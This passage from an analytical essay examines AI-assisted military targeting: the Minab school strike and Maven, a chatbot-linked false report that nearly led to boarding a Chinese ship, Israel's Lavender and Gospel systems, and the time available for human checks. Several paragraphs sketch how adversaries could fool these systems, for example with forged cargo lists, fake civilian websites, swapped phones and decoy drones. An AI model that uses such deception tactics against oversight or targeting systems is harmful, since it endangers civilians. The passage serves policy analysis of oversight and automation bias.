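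After the strike, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Officers must review planned targets more thoroughly and use more public information. Maven still can't correct the official databases.

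Better warnings will do little if commanders can still click past them. The earlier warnings were apparently accurate, and the school was hit anyway. A stricter rule would block approval until a named person had compared the target with a recent image, and would record who lifted the block. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after a strike kills many civilians. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, so such a requirement could have taken effect early in the war.

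The missiles hit the wrong building without Iran having to trick anyone, but an enemy could exploit a database that is ten years out of date. It could move equipment out of listed sites and let the other side bomb empty sheds. The new reliance on public information also has a weakness, because the enemy can write some of it. For example, a military headquarters could put up a website that presents it as a school. Satellite images are harder to fake, so analysts should give them more weight than anything the enemy could have posted.

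### A false report about a Chinese ship

The American military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the same war. CNN reported on 18 September that intelligence had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess information about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, when military planes were already in the air.

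In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report did not explain how the analyst used AI or how anyone discovered the error. Without those details, automation bias is only a guess, though a reasonable one, since people in experiments follow wrong advice from machines. The analyst may instead have formed the theory first and asked the chatbot to support it, or the original information may have been false, in which case a careful analyst without AI might have made the same mistake.

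A record of the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers would probably settle the matter by showing whether the chatbot introduced the nuclear components or repeated them, and whether the analyst looked at anything else afterwards.

Jacquelyn Schneider, whose wargame on nuclear command networks appears earlier, was once an Air Force intelligence officer. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their information came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing. A chatbot can turn a doubtful shipping record into a fluent paragraph, and a commander who reads only that paragraph can't tell that the record was doubtful.

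The people who took the report seriously may never have used the chatbot. If the analyst's superiors received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, they were trusting a colleague. Training people to question a machine's output, as a measure against automation bias, would not have helped them unless someone had labelled the report as AI-assisted.

Someone caught the error, but late enough that one of CNN's sources believed the incident almost started a war. A country that wanted the United States and China to fight could try to cause such an error by placing a forged cargo list where an analyst's software would find it. It would not need access to any American system to do this.

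### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used two targeting systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender helps identify people as suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021.

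The most damaging account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew from a sample that about one in ten had little or no connection to an armed group. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating summarises the claim as officers serving as a "rubber stamp" for the software.

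Checking only that a target was male would have caught very few errors. It would have stopped a strike on a woman whom the software had confused with a male suspect, but not a strike on a man who shared a suspect's name or had bought a suspect's old phone. If the error rate of one in ten held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there wrongly, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

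The Israeli army disputes this, and told The Guardian at the time that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting in The Washington Post later in 2024. On this account, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

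In the first account, the failure was that officers did not check the software's output. In the second, it lay in the standard of proof, which the commanders set and the officers applied. An invented example shows how much the standard can matter. A program scores everyone on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. With a strict cut-off, it lists 1,000 people, 2 per cent of them wrongly. With a looser one, it lists 10,000, 10 per cent of them wrongly. Loosening the cut-off raises the number of innocent people on the list from 20 to 1,000, even with the same program and the same officers.

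If the commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, they decided how many mistaken killings to tolerate. Automation bias, which means trusting a machine too much, does not describe that decision, and better training for the officers would not have changed it.

There is too little evidence to choose between the accounts with much confidence. Abraham's sources were anonymous and may have seen only part of the army's work, while the army has reason to deny the charge. Both accounts could be partly right, since practice may have varied between units and over time. The army could resolve much of the dispute by releasing records of how long officers spent on each recommendation and how many they rejected.

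The officers' testimony also suggests how an armed group could mislead such a system. If Lavender sometimes flagged people because they had a device that once belonged to a militant, militants could hide by giving away their phones, which would endanger whoever received them. The army would use its weapons on the wrong people and count them as militants killed, so, as with the truck claims in Laos, it could not detect the mistake from the count.

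### How much time there was to check

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armies cannot both keep their present form of human oversight and choose targets at machine speed. He wants governments to redesign oversight and agree in advance on which judgments people should keep. The argument is strongest where a decision really has to be fast, and these cases differ greatly in how much speed they required.

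| Case | Time to decide | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Under 4 minutes | A second reading of the altitude |
| Patriot and Tornado | About 1 minute | Waiting, or a wider picture of the air traffic |
| Minab | Not published, but the opening strikes were planned in advance | A recent satellite image |
| Chinese ship | Not published | Not published, though someone found it |
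| Lavender | About 20 seconds per person in one officer's account, which the army disputes | Independent evidence about the person |

Four minutes was long enough for the crew of the Vincennes to take two altitude readings 20 seconds apart, which would have shown that the airliner was climbing. But the check needed someone with no other task, and the men who might have done it were also fighting gunboats. Checking was riskier for the Patriot crew, who could have held fire and watched the flight path but might have died if the missile had been real.

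A school doesn't move, so the people who approved the Minab strike were under a different kind of pressure. If comparing a target with a recent image takes half an hour, 20 analysts working ten hours a day could check the first day's 1,000 targets in two and a half days. They could check 13,000 targets in about 33 days, less than the 38 days that the strikes lasted. The checks might take longer in practice, and some images would be hard to interpret. Still, this estimate suggests that the United States could have checked its targets with a staff no larger than the one Maven is praised for needing.

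Attackers usually hurry their opening strikes to keep the advantage of surprise. If the first strikes take a week, the enemy can hide whatever is left. That justifies striking quickly once the war has started, but it doesn't justify approving the targets quickly beforehand. Speed is easier to justify for mobile launchers, which may be gone in an hour, and easier still for warnings. The Washington Institute quotes an Air Force general who said that AI had cut the time to get threat information to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away because of a false warning usually loses only a little fuel and time, so there is less need to check the warning first.

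The decision to board a Chinese ship should also be made slowly. Summers describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser asks whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser asks whether it would be wise. Even if the report about the ship had been correct, it would have been worth asking whether boarding was wise. The consequences of a clash with China were so serious that it would have been worth taking a day to find the original source of the claim, unless the ship was about to reach port.

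An opponent can also deny operators the time they need to check an automated system's decisions. The Defense Science Board's advice to give Patriot operators more control suited a war with nine ballistic missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. It would be dangerous if a hundred missiles arrived together, because the crew would have to let the software fire. An enemy could therefore use cheap drones that resemble missiles on radar to push a battery back into automatic operation whenever friendly aircraft were returning.
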